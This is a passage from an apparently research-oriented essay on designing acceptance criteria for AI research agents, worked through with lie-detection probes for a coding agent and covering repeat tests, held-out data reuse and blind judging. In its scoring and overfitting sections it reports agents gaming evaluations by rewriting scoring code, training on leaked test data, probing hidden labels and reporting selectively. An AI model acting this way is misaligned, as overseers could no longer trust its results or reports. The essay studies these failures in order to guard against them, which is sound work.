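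| Probe B | 90% | 77% | 84% | Rejected: flags 12% of sarcastic remarks |
| Probe C | 60% | 71% | 60% | Passes on long jobs |
| Probe D | 70% | 59% | 71% | Passes on jobs with a deadline |

Probe A has a higher average than any listed method, but the company already has a better method for each kind of job. Probe C would catch many more lies in long jobs than the text monitor, even though its average is lower. If the company had chosen by average, it would have picked Probe A over Probe C.

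Larson and Van Cleemput's program stops when its bounds give the exact value for every stored object, because no new bound could then improve on them. Similarly, once a listed method catches more than 95% of the lies in a case, no probe can beat it by five points, so people would have to add harder cases.

### How noise passes the rule

Probe D's score may be due to chance. If its true detection rate for lies in jobs with a deadline is 66%, the same as the published probe's, it would still score 71% or more on 200 lies about 8% of the time. A probe that is only as good as the best listed method in all three cases has about a 20% chance of passing in at least one of them. If an agent tries 20 such probes, about four should pass on average. These figures treat the listed scores as exact and the cases as independent.

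Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a classification program. Under one common rule, the system kept the best change if it raised the score on a fixed set of 2,000 examples. Over 30 runs, it accepted about 390 changes, 75 of which brought no improvement or made the program worse when tested on 50,000 separate examples.

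A repeat test removes most of these errors. The agent's probe must again beat the best listed method by five points, this time on 1,000 new lies from the case it passed. A probe that is no better than that method will do this less than once in 1,000 tries. If Probe C now scores 69% and Probe D scores 65%, only C still counts as a finding.

The repeat test also rejects some real improvements. A probe whose true lead is exactly five points will fail about half the time, so the company should set the required lead somewhat below the smallest gain it cares about.

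### Evidence that could count against the claim

The claim about Probe C is now specific enough to be proven false. It is false if the 95% confidence interval for its lead in long jobs lies entirely below five points, or if the interval for its false-alarm rate lies entirely above 2%. The agent has to write down these conditions before the repeat test.

The final test should use models and datasets the agent has never worked with. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, agents learned to group coding solutions by the model that wrote them, then worked out which groups contained more correct answers. A probe could use a similar shortcut if one model had written most of the lies. Since different models have different activations, the agent must submit a procedure for training the probe, and someone else then applies that procedure to a new model.

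The agent may explore freely, but before the repeat test it has to fix its training procedure, its analysis and the case it is claiming. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) shows how much room the agent would otherwise have to choose among results afterwards. Across 2,000 probes, the design of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. Chen and colleagues also froze their agents' plans in advance, but didn't measure how much this helped. The argument for freezing plans rests mainly on the selective reporting that Gunsilius and colleagues found in agents.

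A negative result should earn full credit if the experiment could have found a useful effect. Suppose a new probe catches 58% of lies in long jobs, the same as the published one. With 50 lies, the 95% interval runs from about 44% to 72%, so the new probe might still be much better. With 1,000 lies, the interval runs from 55% to 61%, which rules out a five-point improvement, so only this second result should earn credit.

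Reports of negative results should also name the methods they cover. An earlier study found probes ineffective at detecting lies about a model's hidden goal, but Hollinsworth and colleagues later trained probes that worked very well in the same setting. If a test uncovers a new way for probes to fail, people can add it to the list of cases, as Graffiti did with counterexamples.

### The scorer and the judges

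Someone other than the agent has to run the scoring. In early trials of *PostTrainBench* (2026), which had agents train language models, a coding agent rewrote the evaluation software to raise its score. The same problem led Lenat to protect part of Eurisko's code.

An agent that can learn the answers can game the score even when the code is protected. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained models on a public dataset labelled "train" that contained the test questions, often without recognising the problem. Wen and colleagues' agents recovered hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The scorer should therefore keep the final test data private and return only a pass or a fail.

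Reading the agent's records afterwards is a weaker safeguard. Li and colleagues asked eight models to find the exact commands that made up a hack. The typical record had 264 commands, only one of which was a hack. The best model scored 65 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed hacks and false accusations. The researchers had inserted most of the hacks themselves. Their agents rarely hacked when the instructions explicitly forbade it, so the specification should explicitly forbid hacking, but it can't rely on that instruction.

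Importance is the hardest part to score. People who would use the results could compare summaries in pairs and choose the one more likely to change what they do. The summaries would share a format and not reveal whether a person or an agent did the work. Some pairs would include a known trivial result, such as the probe for city locations, to check that the judges are paying attention. The judges should see finished results, since the reviewers in Si and colleagues' study overrated untested AI ideas. Their votes would decide which findings deserve more work but wouldn't affect whether a finding counts as true.

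### The finished specification

| Clause | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| **Question:** Would a probe help the company catch more false reports without more false alarms? | Precedent from Graffiti, with some support from Li and colleagues' experiment |
| **Rivals:** Say what each probe would do if it tracked disobedience, unlikely wording or the instructions instead of lying. | Experiment |
| **Known results:** Compare every probe with the four listed methods. | Precedent from discovery programs |
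| **Improvement:** Beat all four by five points in a named case, then again on 1,000 new lies. | Precedent for the rule, experiment for the danger of noise |
| **Refutation:** State in advance which result would make the claim false. | Inference |
| **New material:** Pass a final test on unfamiliar models and datasets. | Experiment |
| **Fixed plan:** Submit the procedure and analysis before the repeat test. | Inference from experiments on selective reporting |
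| **Negative results:** Earn full credit if the test could have detected a five-point lead. | Inference |
| **Scoring:** Use a separate scorer that returns only a pass or a fail. | Experiment, with a precedent in Eurisko |
| **Importance:** Let people who would use the results compare them blind. | Inference |

None of these studies tested all ten clauses together, and a clause supported by an experiment may work less well here than in the original setting.

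### Published problem statements

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes research problems for its Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers. Its *Our priority research areas* sets two broad goals, which are to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try to, and to design systems that don't try. The individual problems are narrower. One problem in UK AISI's *Interpretability* is whether people can determine when AI systems are lying, and how to argue that techniques developed on current models will work on future ones.

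*UK AISI's Alignment Team* describes how the team sketches an argument that a system would be safe, looks for gaps in it, and tries to turn those gaps into well-defined problems. Solving one of these problems therefore fills a known gap in the argument. This is a more systematic way to find a useful question than imagining a company's needs, as in the example above.

Each entry in UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* has a summary, a reason why the problem matters and a list of subproblems, and some also list suggested reading. A few of the subproblems include something close to an acceptance test. One is to produce a benchmark of AI research advice, with evidence that scores don't simply follow general progress in AI, so a benchmark on which every more capable model did better would fail. Another is to produce test environments in which the best models do the main task reasonably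 well and weaker models do much worse.

The questions about lie detection include no baseline to beat and no result that would count as failure. This is reasonable for human researchers, who can propose their own tests and whom the funder can question before paying for the work. An agent given only those questions could respond with the trivial probe for city locations.

### Fixing the goal without fixing the workflow

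The specification says little about how the agent should spend its time. Wen and colleagues tried giving agents a fixed sequence of steps: propose ideas, plan, write code, run a small test, train in full, analyse the results and start again. The agents did worse than they did without prescribed steps. When an idea depended on an untested assumption, following the sequence led them to start full training too soon. Without the sequence, they first ran a quick, small experiment to check the assumption. Wen and colleagues observed this in trials during development, which they didn't repeat at full scale.

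Detailed guidance can still help if it describes the result instead of the steps. Li and colleagues' agent spent five rounds building a benchmark about faulty training code and made little progress. They then continued the work in two copies and gave one copy three requirements: the benchmark had to set tasks that take several hours, use complete source files, and grade repairs by how the code behaves. The agent decided how to meet them. Its own model scored 64.2 on the best benchmark from that copy and 88.1 on the best from the other, with lower scores meaning a harder benchmark.

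The fixed plan is the main exception in the probe specification because it has to come before the repeat test. The plan doesn't restrict earlier exploration.

### Each clause becomes a target

An agent optimizing to pass will look for the easiest way to satisfy each clause. It could run the four listed methods with poor settings, so the scorer has to run them. It could divide the jobs into hundreds of narrow cases until its probe did best on one by luck, so people have to choose the cases. It could write a persuasive summary of a minor result, so someone else should write the summaries for the judges.

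Different kinds of checks are harder to satisfy with a single trick. Li and colleagues' agent could have made its benchmarks hard by making them impossible. Its own model scored 47.4 on the hardest version it had produced so far, but a separate quality check rejected the tasks as not feasible. The agent went back to an earlier version and eventually reached a score of 43.5 with tasks that passed every check. Other reviews found two problems that the scores alone would not have revealed: answers leaked into the task files, and a source that the agent had cited but never retrieved.

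More clauses also mean more chances to reject good work. If ten independent checks each wrongly rejected 5% of good findings, about 40% of good findings would fail at least one check. The company should drop any check that rarely catches a bad finding.

### How held-out tests wear out

A held-out test becomes less reliable each time an agent uses it. The agent never sees the examples, but each score reveals something about them, and that information shapes its later ideas. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes this problem and gives an algorithm for checking many such ideas safely. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) argues that the method can handle only a limited number of bad hypotheses, so an agent that produces them freely could quickly make the test unusable.

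Returning only a pass or a fail makes it easier to measure how much the agent could have adapted to the test data. After ten submissions, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of results. The agent's next probe can depend on the test data only through that sequence, so it is one of at most 1,024 probes. A significance threshold of 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, corrects for all of them.

Sun and colleagues use a more refined version of this calculation. In round *t*, after *p* earlier acceptances and with *K* candidates in each round, the threshold for each candidate is

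α / [*t*(*t* + 1) × (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) × C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*^(*p* + 1)]

Here α is the acceptable chance of at least one false acceptance in the whole run, and C(*t* − 1, *p*) is the number of ways to choose which earlier rounds had an acceptance. In round 50, with three earlier acceptances, eight candidates and α = 0.05, the threshold is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴. If a candidate and the current program had different outcomes on 400 tasks, the candidate would have to win about 69% of them.

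Despite this strictness, the method improved accuracy by 7.02 percentage points and accepted no false changes in 30 runs. The rule that accepted 75 false changes improved accuracy by 7.04 points. The stricter method accepted only about three changes per run instead of 13, so a few large improvements must have produced most of the gain. On a problem that requires many small improvements, such a strict threshold could stop progress altogether.

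In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) found much less reason to worry about overfitting. Agents developed models for eight datasets and saw a score after each attempt. These scores stayed close to the models' results on data the agents never used. Agents that saw only whether an attempt had beaten their previous best did at least as well.

The two findings are compatible. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the rule that accepted 75 false changes overstated the final improvement by only 0.43 points. Reusing a test may therefore do little harm when the goal is one good final model, but it is much more serious when an agent reports every accepted change as a discovery, because about a fifth of those reports would be false.

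Bertran and colleagues also found a way to detect overfitting. They gave agents direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data. The researchers then gave a fresh agent the training data and a description of each method in at most 128 tokens (words or parts of words). The fresh agent failed to reproduce the method's performance at all 38 of those checkpoints, but at only 6 of the other 64. The company could add this test by asking a fresh agent to rebuild Probe C from a short description.

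It should also limit how many probes it checks against the 1,000 new lies before replacing them, and use the data from unfamiliar models only once.

### Unexpected discoveries and late recognition

A narrow question can lead a research agent to ignore something more important. While studying false reports, it might notice that a probe responds whenever the coding agent realises someone is testing it. That wouldn't answer the company's question, so the research agent would get no credit for following it up.

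The company could reserve part of the budget, perhaps a fifth, for observations like this. The agent would describe what it saw and propose a test that could refute its explanation. If people thought the idea worth pursuing, they would write a new specification for it. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* gives human researchers a similar option by encouraging proposals on problems that aren't on its list. The figure of a fifth is a guess, because no experiment has compared different amounts.

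Judges can also be wrong about which results will matter. The company can keep the data and code for every finding that passes the evidence tests, including those the judges rank low, and have new judges reassess the findings a few years later. It could also follow up a few random low-ranked findings to see how often the judges miss something useful.

None of this helps the agent choose a project whose value will appear only in 20 years. Fajtlowicz's harmonic index would have failed the first clause, so an agent could have pursued it only with the reserved part of the budget.
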